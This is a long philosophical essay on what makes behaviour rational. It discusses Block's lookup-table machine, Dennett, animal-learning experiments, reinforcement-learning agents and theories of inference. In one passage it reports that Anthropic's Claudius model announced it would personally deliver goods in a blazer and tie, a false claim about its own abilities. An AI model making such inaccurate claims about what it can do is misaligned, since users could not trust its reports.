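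Block answers that the machine only needs to be conceivable, not buildable. The claim that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He adds that the programmers could shrink the table with tricks such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or aiming to match an ordinary person, who gets bored and stops listening. He admits that these tricks only delay the explosion, but they might delay it for long enough.

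Block credits Dennett with a better version of the objection about size, which is that intelligence may be the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. A person copes with an endless variety of remarks using a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, while the table would have to be vastly larger. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system works, not only on what it does. Dennett's defenders could say that the condition is very mild, since we could check it by measuring the machine without opening it. But a machine's size is not part of its behaviour, so Block seems right that the new condition abandons the original definition.

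Block also doubts that the new condition would exclude every impostor. A computer could imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and the amount of calculation wouldn't grow exponentially as the conversation went on. Block thinks this computer would only be doing physics. This example is weaker than the table, because a sufficiently detailed simulation would also reproduce the organisation of your brain, which many philosophers think would be enough for thought. Block concedes that this part of his case is incomplete.

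Another reply is that the conversation does display intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the table. Dennett's followers could then say that we found a real pattern by taking the intentional stance but credited it to the wrong party. Block agrees that the intelligence is the programmers', since any clever pun the machine makes is one that a programmer thought of. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. A machine that could learn and solve problems would still have intelligence of its own, even though people programmed it, just as children have their own intelligence although their parents raised them.

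The fact that programmers wrote the table can't fully explain why the machine seems unintelligent, though. In a footnote, Block imagines an identical machine that comes into existence by cosmic accident. No programmers can take credit for this one, but he still considers it unintelligent because it only looks things up. Anyone who identifies rationality with a pattern in behaviour must either call the accidental machine rational or require something more than the pattern.

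A third group of replies concerns inputs that the programmers didn't foresee. If they finished the table last year, the machine can't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent. The table also runs out when the hour is over, but people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years. A natural objection is that a person stops only because she dies, whereas the machine stops because its table has no more entries. Block accepts the difference, but points out that we can describe it only by referring to their internal mechanisms, which his opponents wanted to avoid.

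Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but it isn't clear that it helps his argument. The suitor would give himself away if the friend left, whereas the machine has a sensible answer to everything for the full hour. If its behaviour is defective during that hour, the defect must lie in where the words come from, which is close to Block's own view.

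Block says much less about what intelligence does require. He says that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles, and that he wishes he could say more. He isn't sure what he would conclude if humans themselves turned out to work by looking up stored replies. His argument refutes the claim that sensible behaviour is all there is to intelligence, but behaviour is still very good evidence of intelligence. No table of that size could exist in our universe, so anything that passes a long and varied test must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

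### Having a mind and being rational

Dennett's stance assumes both that a system has beliefs and desires and that it acts rationally on them. Datteri argues that people can make either assumption without the other, and that researchers who study how people think about robots have mostly tested only whether people make the first.

His main example is a questionnaire called the Instance test, which has 34 scenarios about a humanoid robot named iCub. In one of them, three photographs show iCub playing cards, leaning towards its opponent while he looks away, and sitting up again. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Someone who chooses the first description attributes a goal to the robot, but the researchers can't tell from her answer whether she expects it to pursue that goal sensibly.

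The difference matters for prediction. Suppose two observers agree that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its battery is low and its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes that it will do whatever is most rational. The other has noticed that it turns towards whichever room it believes the station is in. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But the second observer may also have noticed that under certain conditions the robot turns in a full circle and stops. This is neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational, and the first observer would not expect it. Datteri even allows for a robot that follows a fallacy, concluding that today is Friday because it believes that if today is Friday, it is laundry day, and that it is laundry day.

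An observer can also assume that a system is rational without assuming that it has a mind. In the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis, a researcher specifies a system's goal, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits and then derives the best behaviour. The researcher doesn't refer to beliefs or desires in any of these steps. Similarly, we can sensibly say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range without saying that the thermostat wants to do so.

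Datteri writes about what people attribute to robots, not about what robots have, but his argument still creates a difficulty for Dennett. If an observer can predict a system by ascribing beliefs to it together with a list of habits, then successfully predicting it from its beliefs does not show that it is rational. Dennett could reply that habits can occasionally supplement the beliefs, but that a system with only fallacious habits would give us no reason to ascribe those beliefs in the first place. If the robot's "belief" that it is Friday never led to anything appropriate to Fridays, it would be hard to say what made it a belief about Friday. This reply is plausible for extreme cases, but it doesn't cover the many systems in between, which behave sensibly in some respects and merely regularly in others.

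Datteri also complains that Dennett never defined rationality, and quotes his remark "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". Without a definition, observers can protect the assumption of rationality from almost any evidence. If the robot heads away from the kitchen, they can suppose it believes there is a better docking station in the dining room. The same method made Ben's circular preferences look consistent.

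A 1995 experiment with infants by György Gergely and colleagues shows how a precise definition helps. One group of 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its destination. Another group saw the same curved path, but with the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one. They apparently expected it to reach its destination by the most direct route. Datteri thinks the experiment tests for both halves of the intentional stance. But by his own distinction, the infants may have attributed a goal to the ball without attributing beliefs or desires to it, as Anderson does with the thermostat.

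### When a non-rational explanation is better

Language models have made this a practical problem because they can behave impressively and then do something that looks absurd. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the models' users to social scientists who encounter strange behaviour in another culture and wonder whether they should ever call it irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists have developed for such cases. They think these approaches also help us see when it is better to explain behaviour in non-rational terms.

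Suppose a language model explains a difficult proof correctly but miscounts the letters in a short word. If we treat it as a rational agent, we have to conclude that it is careless or strangely ignorant of spelling. The design stance offers a better explanation. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. The model never received the letters separately, so it didn't reason badly about letters it had been given. From this explanation we can also predict similar mistakes in other tasks that depend on spelling, which we couldn't do by calling the model careless.

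One bad answer therefore does not show that a system is irrational, let alone arational. A person who misjudges the lengths of two lines in an optical illusion is still rational, even though the best explanation of her mistake is how her visual system works. The intentional stance stops being justified only when we need explanations like this so often that we can no longer use it to predict much of the system's behavior.

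Someone who accepts Dennett's theory can therefore still say that a system "only behaves rationally", meaning that the pattern which justified calling it rational is narrower than it looked and breaks down under wider testing. They can't mean that the system behaves as a rational agent would in every situation but lacks some inner ingredient. Shevlin suggests a similar standard for language models, under which psychological descriptions are appropriate if they track patterns that remain stable across contexts, but not if they rest on a single odd conversation.

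ELIZA fails this test quickly. When told about a father who is afraid of everyone, it asks a fitting question, but it only looks for key words, so it would respond in much the same way to the remark that "father" has six letters. A chess computer passes every test on the board, but its "beliefs" are only about chess. Shevlin thinks this narrowness separates it from language models, whose belief-like states cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions.

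Attributing intentions to a language model also sometimes leads to wrong predictions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending-machine business in its offices. Shevlin recalls that the model announced it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An observer who took this as a sincere intention and predicted a delivery would have been wrong, since Claudius had no body, but could still have relied on it to answer in grammatical English and keep to the subject of vending machines. On Dennett's view, such a system doesn't need a single verdict, because it is rational only where the pattern holds.

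It is harder to know how widely to test an AI system than how widely to test a person. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas AI systems can excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones. An employer who sees an accountant handle three difficult tax returns can reasonably trust her with a fourth. The same three successes are weaker evidence about a language model, so an observer needs many more kinds of test before concluding that the pattern of success is robust.

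Block's table is the hard case for identifying rationality with a robust pattern. It would pass any test that fits within its 30 turns, but it has no reply stored for the thirty-first. Someone who holds this view could call the table's rationality merely apparent because the pattern ends there. But most people who share Block's reaction think the machine was not rational even on the first turn, when its behaviour was still perfect, and they can be right only if it matters how a reply is produced.

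## Acting for a reason

Block's argument implies that an agent's rationality depends on how it produces its behaviour, but leaves open how a rational agent must do so. Most philosophers of action hold that an act is rational in the agent's own right only if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it, and cause it because of what they are about. The woman with the umbrella meets this condition if she goes to the stand because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Block's machine fails it because its replies come from stored sentences rather than from beliefs about the subject of the conversation.

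### Which reason was hers?

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a person's reason for acting is the belief and desire that actually caused her to act. If the woman's umbrella matches her coat and she also knows that rain is coming, we can't tell from a list of everything in favour of taking the umbrella which consideration moved her. Philosophers who reject Davidson's view need another account of the "because" in "she took it because of the rain". Some appeal to the goal she was aiming at, but a goal may move her through a state of mind that represents it, and then the explanation is still causal.

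The criterion also requires that the states have their effects because of their content. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes an example from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had been nonsense. Similarly, if a quirk of someone's brain made every thought of rain set off a sneeze, the thought would cause the sneeze without being a reason for it.

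### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson himself described the best-known difficulty for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that the rope slips through his hands. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go for a reason, or even on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

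The content of his thoughts mattered too, since a wish for food would not have made him tremble. So even with its clause about content, the criterion gives only a necessary condition. The reasons must also cause the act "in the right way", and causal theorists have tried to say what that way is.

One repair requires events to follow the agent's plan. This works well for the case of a gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the victim to death. It works less well for the climber. Suppose he decides to loosen his grip in a minute, and the decision unnerves him so much that he loses it now. We could say that the timing was not as planned, but his nerves might instead fail at exactly the planned moment.

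Another repair requires that the intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. But every intention works through a long series of events in the brain and muscles, so we need a way to tell which intermediate events prevent the movement from being an action.

A third, more informative proposal is that when someone acts on an intention, the details of the movement depend on the details of the intention. A climber who meant to let out ten centimetres of rope would let out about ten centimetres, and would correct himself if he felt it running too fast. The movements of trembling hands don't depend on an intention in this way, so the proposal explains why the climber's case is deviant. However, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke offers a counterexample in which a neuroscientist reads a person's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves so that his body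 carries them out. The movements match the intentions in every detail, but it is doubtful whether they are the person's own actions.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a belief and a desire to cause an act done for a reason, and no repair has won general agreement. Safaei's view that an agent responds to a reason by exercising a competence offers another approach, since the climber exercised no skill in losing his grip. But it needs an account of what exercising a competence is, which may raise the same problem. Sensitivity is still useful, even if it doesn't complete the definition. If a belief and a desire are guiding an act, changing either should change the act in the appropriate direction, and experimenters can check whether it does.

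### A thermostat, a plant and a bird

It is puzzling how the content of a state could make any difference to what the state causes. Muscles respond to electrical signals, whatever those signals are about. Dretske's solution was to look at how the connection between the state and the behaviour came about. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for action:

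1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

A young bird eats a brightly marked insect and gets sick. Seeing such insects puts the bird's visual system into a particular state, and after the bad meal that state makes it turn away. If the state had indicated harmless beetles instead, the bird would not have learned to turn away. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now controls the bird's behaviour. Dretske called this minimal rationality. It doesn't require the bird to deliberate or to be right. If the bird later refuses a tasty insect with the same markings, it has made a mistake, but one that makes sense given what it takes the insect to be.

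A thermostat also has an internal state that is correlated with the temperature and switches on the heating. But an engineer connected that state to the heating, and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske gives a similar example of a plant, the scarlet gilia. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, when moths that prefer pale flowers replace hummingbirds as its pollinators. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change. Natural selection made this connection by favouring ancestors that changed colour at the right time. For Dretske, this explains why such plants exist, but nothing in an individual plant's history gave its inner state control over its flowers because of what that state indicates.

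Dennett objected that Dretske had not shown why learning should matter so much more than evolution or design. Suppose a second bird hatches with the same aversion and wiring that the first bird acquired. The two birds behave alike for the same present causes, yet on Dretske's account only the first acts for a reason. The reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents is, as Butlin remarks, simple but unsatisfying. A better reply may be that a learner can usually revise what it has learned. If the insects became harmless, a bird that could find this out would change its behaviour, whereas a gilia would go on changing colour for moths that had died out. But this reply relies on a present ability to revise rather than a history of learning, so it preserves the contrast between the bird and the plant but somewhat weakens Dretske's explanation of it.

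### Reasons that belong to one context

Even a bird that revises its behaviour may be unable to use what it knows in other contexts. Some philosophers conclude that it has no reasons of its own, because they think having a reason requires being able to draw all sorts of inferences from it. Hurley rejects this in *Making sense of animals* and argues that animals can live on "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they cannot apply elsewhere.

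Hurley sets two requirements. The first is that the animal can pursue one goal by different means as its perceptions change, and use one means for different goals. The second is that it can make mistakes. A thermostat meets the first in a simple way, because it produces whatever output will bring the room to the target temperature. It fails the second because, if it heats a room to 23 degrees, nothing in its workings determines whether it has failed to reach 20 or succeeded in reaching 23. Hurley thinks an animal can make real mistakes because its control of its behaviour is more complex and because evolution has given its behaviour a function. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that it is equally hard to explain how creatures with language can make mistakes in following a rule. Unlike Dretske, she therefore thinks evolution can help make a reason the animal's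 own.

Her main illustration is an experiment by the psychologist Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee called Sheba. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, that dish went to another chimpanzee and she got the other one. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, and so got fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with the numerals 1 to 4, which Sheba had already learned to use. Without further training, Sheba began to point to the smaller number, and so got more sweets. When the sweets were put back in the dishes, she returned to pointing to the larger amount.

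Hurley doubts that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't resist pointing at food. Her doubt rests on a later experiment in which five chimpanzees also chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If the difficulty were resisting temptation, these mixed choices should have been especially hard, because only one side was tempting. Three of the five did as well on them as on pairs of numerals. The other two performed at chance, one favouring sweets and the other numerals, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Hurley's claim doesn't depend on it, because it requires only that a reason could be available in one setting and not in another.

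People also reason better in some contexts than in others. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95% of people get it wrong. They do much better when a rule of the same form says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that testing it means looking for cheats. Nobody concludes from their failure on the first task that they had no reason for turning over the right cards in the second. Hurley adds that people, unlike animals, may have a general ability to reason this way and fail to use it.

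Stephen Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, instead holds that infants, dogs and rats fit their actions to a purpose without acting for reasons, and that people often do the same. The dispute is partly about how much the word "reason" should imply, but both sides need to know which animal behaviour depends on beliefs and desires.

### Rats that stop wanting sugar

It is hard to tell whether an agent acts for a reason just by watching it. Bennett (1991) notes in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that presses a lever may want food and believe that pressing brings it, or it may press out of habit.

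The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way around this in 1990, and they restate and defend it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They count an act as intentional only if it results from a rational interaction between a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act will bring it about. This gives two tests. The animal should adjust its behavior if the experimenter changes whether the act produces the outcome, and also if the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome.

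In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats' lever pressing depends on their desire for the food it earns. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then injected the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill, some after eating the food they had worked for and others after eating the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, those that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than those made ill after the free food.

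The design rules out several simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. Pressing the lever had never made a rat sick, and because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. The experiment doesn't show whether they did this by inference or through a chain of associations.

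Long training can remove this sensitivity. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Later experimenters have not always reproduced the effect of long training, especially in people. When it does occur, two rats can press the same lever in the same way, but only the one with less training does so because of what it wants. The criterion therefore applies to individual acts, since the same animal may act for a reason at one time and from habit at another.

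The test can also miss real desires. Hurley reports that when experimenters pair sugar with nausea, rats at once become less eager to approach the place where it arrives, but keep pressing the lever for it until they have tasted it again. They apparently know in one sense that the sugar is bad, but have yet to learn it in another. Heyes and Dickinson mention a similar problem: a change from hunger to thirst alters how rats work for sugar solution only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that rats without that experience weren't acting on a desire.

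### Chicks that chased their food away

Approaching food looks at least as purposeful as pressing a lever, but it adapts much less well when the experimenter changes its consequences. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If one of these chicks stood 8 centimetres from the cup and walked 3 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 6 centimetres away, and the gap grew to 11. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the cup so that it would catch up.

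For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did. It still moved away as they approached, but they could reach it by walking twice the original distance. In each group of 20, Hershberger moved only the cup for half the chicks and their whole visible surroundings for the rest.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and succeeded on a trial if it reached the cup within a minute. When the cup moved half as far, the two groups succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials. When it moved twice as far, they succeeded on 22% and 35%. Most of the time these chicks chased the cup away. On the last day Hershberger switched off the motor, and all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the failures were not due to weakness or lack of appetite.

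Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the chicks' approach was not an intentional action, because it did not depend on a belief that approaching would get them the food. They accept that a rat's lever pressing can be intentional, because rats press less when pressing stops producing food. Hershberger, who ran the chick experiment, thought instead that a chick intends to see the food getting closer and automatically moves in the way that normally achieves this. On his account, the chick has an intention but no flexible means of carrying it out.

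The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that success on about 30% of trials might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Eventually the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon stopped pecking. The food then arrived again, so the signal regained its attraction and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice over 40 trials. Occasional rewards for pecking can't explain this pattern, because the pecking returned as a result of the pigeon getting food when it didn't peck.

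This reply is convincing about the pigeon but less so about the chicks, whose behaviour might not have followed the same cycle. The chicks were also less than two weeks old and had hardly walked before. Sheba's case suggests that an animal can fail to follow a rule when food is in front of it, yet follow the same rule in other situations. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about one kind of behaviour at one age, not about whether chickens have beliefs.

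Heyes and Dickinson argue more generally that natural selection makes many unthinking responses look rational in the conditions where they evolved. In a normal runway, a chick that believed approaching the cup would get it food would behave the same way as a chick that was merely drawn to the cup. Researchers can distinguish them only in an unusual situation where the two chicks would behave differently.

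### Agents trained by reward

Dretske thought that an artificial system could not be genuinely intelligent, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin notes that this was surprising even in 1993, since Dretske had already written about artificial networks that learn. Butlin argues that Dretske's three conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, develops an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. But it pursues no goal, because during training it receives the right answer after each picture, and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

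A system trained by reinforcement learning receives rewards for the results of what it does, and its outputs affect its later inputs. Butlin proposes that such systems are agents because they learn to do one thing for the sake of something later. In a common method called Q-learning, the system stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

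R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a game begins in a room with two doors. The left door gives 3 points and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a second room, where a lever gives 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let the system correct each estimate by the full error. The first time it pulls the lever, the error is 10, so the lever's estimate becomes 10. The next time it takes the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so that door's estimate becomes 9. The system now ranks the right door above the left one, although the left one gives points sooner.

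This is instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense, but the system would fail the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. Suppose we set the lever's reward to 0, start the system in the second room until it has learned this, and then return it to the first room. Its estimate for the right door is still 9, because it hasn't used that door since the change, so it goes right. It has never stored the fact that the door leads to the lever separately from the value of what the lever gives. In this respect it resembles the rat with 500 rewards. A system that did store the two separately could work out at once that it should go left.

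Engineers can also build in such a separation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, start from Davidson's idea that an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions, and design an agent in which both are explicit quantities. In their example, the agent moves through a T-shaped maze that contains cheese and an electric shock, and it can consult a cue before choosing an arm. An observer can trace each choice to the agent's probabilities for where things are and its preferences over what it might find. Wilson and colleagues attribute any odd behaviour to faulty beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the agent's model, never to its way of choosing, so the design guarantees that the agent is rational. Their proposal shows how a machine could satisfy the causal criterion, but it doesn't test whether systems trained by reward do.

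Thomas Bush and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that had learned by reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found internal states that indicated, for individual squares, the direction in which the network would later push a box. When they altered these states, the network changed its route to match the altered plan. So the network's plans helped to cause its moves, and the moves depended on the content of the plans, a sensitivity that the climber's trembling hands lacked. But the experimenters changed only the network's plans and not its goal, so they did not carry out the devaluation test for desire.

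## Inference and mere association

The rats that pressed a lever less after coming to dislike the food it earned may have made an inference: pressing brings this food, this food is bad, so pressing isn't worth the effort. Or the lever may have reminded them of the food, which may have brought back the nausea. They would press less in either case, but they would have reasoned only in the first.

People make both inferences and mere associations all the time. A man who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet is making an inference. The rain is a reason to believe that the ground is wet, and he treats it as one. If he hears the word "salt" and thinks of pepper, that is a mere association. One thought still causes the next, but salt is no reason to believe anything about pepper. He thinks of pepper only because the two have gone together in his past experience.

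Only the inference can be rational or irrational. The man reasoned badly if he knew that a tarpaulin had covered the ground all night, but thinking of pepper is not something that can be done well or badly. An agent that only associated ideas would therefore be arational, however sensible its behaviour looked.

Inferences also respond to evidence in a way that associations don't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine someone who learns that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. She will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. To weaken an association, by contrast, an experimenter has to present one item repeatedly without the other (extinction) or pair it with something of the opposite value (counterconditioning). Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, quote the example of a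 diner who vomits after eating poisoned lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish. She knows that the fish itself was not to blame, but its smell still makes her feel sick. They use the same test to argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate.

The test is useful but not conclusive. People sometimes stick to bad inferences regardless of the evidence, and an animal can usually get new evidence only through new experience, which may look just like extinction. We still need an account of what an inference is.

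### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One belief can cause another without the second being inferred from the first. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) borrows a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee as a result and then finds a stain on his shirt. His belief that he sees Aline helps to cause his belief that his shirt is stained, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. The case resembles that of the climber who lost his grip, and it may suggest that inference only requires a more direct causal connection.

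Boghossian's second example shows that directness isn't enough for inference. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. Nothing comes between the two thoughts, and the second depends on what the first is about. But he doesn't infer the suffering from the fun, because he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of it. Boghossian concludes that someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. People can still infer badly, because the premises don't have to actually support the conclusion.

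The condition also explains other features of reasoning. A scientist won't mind hearing that her data make her conclusion only probable, but a mathematician will be upset to hear the same about his proof, because they took their premises to give different kinds of support. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who doesn't know the proof couldn't infer it directly from them, even if she were willing to be irrational, because she can't take the axioms to support it. The condition also explains why there is something self-defeating about saying "It rained, so the ground is wet, but that doesn't follow."

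In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) also argues from responsibility. We hold people responsible for how they reason but not for the associations that occur to them, which makes sense if reasoning is something they do. Mark Richard objects that people can be responsible for things they don't do, as a vice-president for quality control is responsible for widgets that others assemble. Perhaps our conclusions come from processes we never observe, and we are responsible for them because we can check and reject them. Boghossian replies that this would make us responsible for keeping a belief, not for the reasoning that led to it. He adds that checking a belief requires the same kind of explicit reasoning he is describing.

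This is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't show that we can be held responsible for every inference. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we think we gain by inference. The man who concludes that the ground is wet probably doesn't notice himself thinking that his premises support that conclusion. Boghossian answers that the taking can be tacit. Someone with a new phone follows the steps for unlocking it deliberately at first, and later follows them while thinking about something else. Tacit guidance is plausible in her case because she once learned the steps explicitly, but few people ever learned explicitly that a premise about rain and a conditional linking rain to wet ground support the conclusion that the ground is wet.

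### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. Carroll's example came from geometry, but the rain will do just as well:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the ground is wet.
3. So the ground is wet.

The tortoise accepts 1 and 2 but not 3. Achilles asks it to grant that if 1 and 2 are true, then 3 is true. The tortoise adds this to its beliefs and still doesn't accept 3. Achilles can then ask it to grant that if 1, 2 and the new statement are all true, then 3 is true, and the tortoise grants that too. They can go on like this forever, because each step only adds another belief, and the tortoise never draws the conclusion from the beliefs it has.

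This is a problem for the taking condition if taking is a belief. The belief that 1 and 2 support 3 is very close to the statement that Achilles added. If it leads to the conclusion by serving as a further premise, the thinker needs another belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Treating the belief as a background belief instead of a premise doesn't solve the problem because, as Boghossian points out, the difference between the two is that the thinker bases the conclusion on the premise, and basing is what he was trying to explain.

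He therefore considered whether taking might consist in following a rule. Suppose a woman has a rule of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. She treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply, so following a rule seems to include taking. But to apply the rule, she apparently has to recognise that such an email has arrived and infer that she must answer it now. The account would then be circular, because inference would require following a rule, which would itself require inference.

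In 2012 Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as a basic notion that cannot be analysed further. This stops the regress, but it gives us no way to tell whether an unfamiliar agent is following a rule or only conforming to it. He acknowledged that reasoning might then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more optimistic and divides the problem into two questions. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion without inferring that they do. He answers that the thinker does this by intuition, when it strikes her vividly that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too. The second is how taking the premises to support the conclusion then leads her to draw it. Here he compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends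 to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her intention is general, but it controls her strokes without her inferring anything.

The tennis player example shows that a general state can guide what someone does without a further inference, but it also makes it less clear why inference needs taking at all. If her intention can produce a stroke without her also having to approve the step, the belief that it rained might produce the belief that the ground is wet just as directly. Wright (2012), who also compares inference with rational action, concludes that we should drop the taking condition. Boghossian would reply that without it we could not distinguish the man who infers from the depressive who associates.

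Another possibility is that taking is a feeling. Chudnoff notes in *Inferential Seemings* that following an argument to its conclusion feels different from agreeing with every line without seeing how the conclusion follows. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* develops a related proposal, on which appreciating that a conclusion follows is an epistemic feeling, of the kind we use to monitor many of our mental processes. A feeling is not a statement, so Achilles can't add it to his list of premises. But the depressive's gloomy thought might also come with a feeling that it is right, so the proposal needs to specify which feelings count.

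### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress by denying that basic inference involves any attitude towards the premises and the conclusion together. They begin with cases in which people seem to infer without noticing. You are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously register the front door opening, but a moment later you believe that your roommate is home. An association could explain this if your roommate is the one who usually opens the door. But suppose it is usually your nosy landlord, and you know he is abroad. An association would then make you think of the landlord, so you have probably used what you know to rule him out.

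Some experiments also point to unconscious inference. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, followed by p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made q easier for them to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. This fits a logical rule, since p does not follow from q, even given "if p then q". But it does not rule out association, because some associations are stronger in one direction, and the participants had read p before q.

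Effort justification is harder to explain by association. Students who endure a harsh hazing to join a fraternity tend to like it more than students who join a similar one without hazing. If they only associated the fraternity with the hazing, they should like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that each student unconsciously reasons that he would be stupid to suffer so much for a mediocre group, that he isn't stupid, and that the group must therefore be excellent. People with low self-esteem don't show the effect, as we would expect if they lacked the premise that they aren't stupid.

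They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. It has three conditions:

1. Both thoughts have a structure like that of a sentence, with parts that combine in a definite way. (A picture can be cut up anywhere and each piece still shows something, so it lacks such a structure.)
2. A rule built into the mind leads from the first thought to the second because of their structure, whatever they are about.
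3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

For example, a mind might have a built-in rule that leads from any thought of the form "X is an adjective-noun" to "X is a noun". It would move from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would do the same for black dogs. The rule need not be a good one, since this one also leads from "this is a fake diamond" to "this is a diamond". Calling the rule built in means that the mind will always make the transition unless something below the level of thought interferes, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or even be able to state it, so the rule is not another premise that Achilles must add to the tortoise's list.

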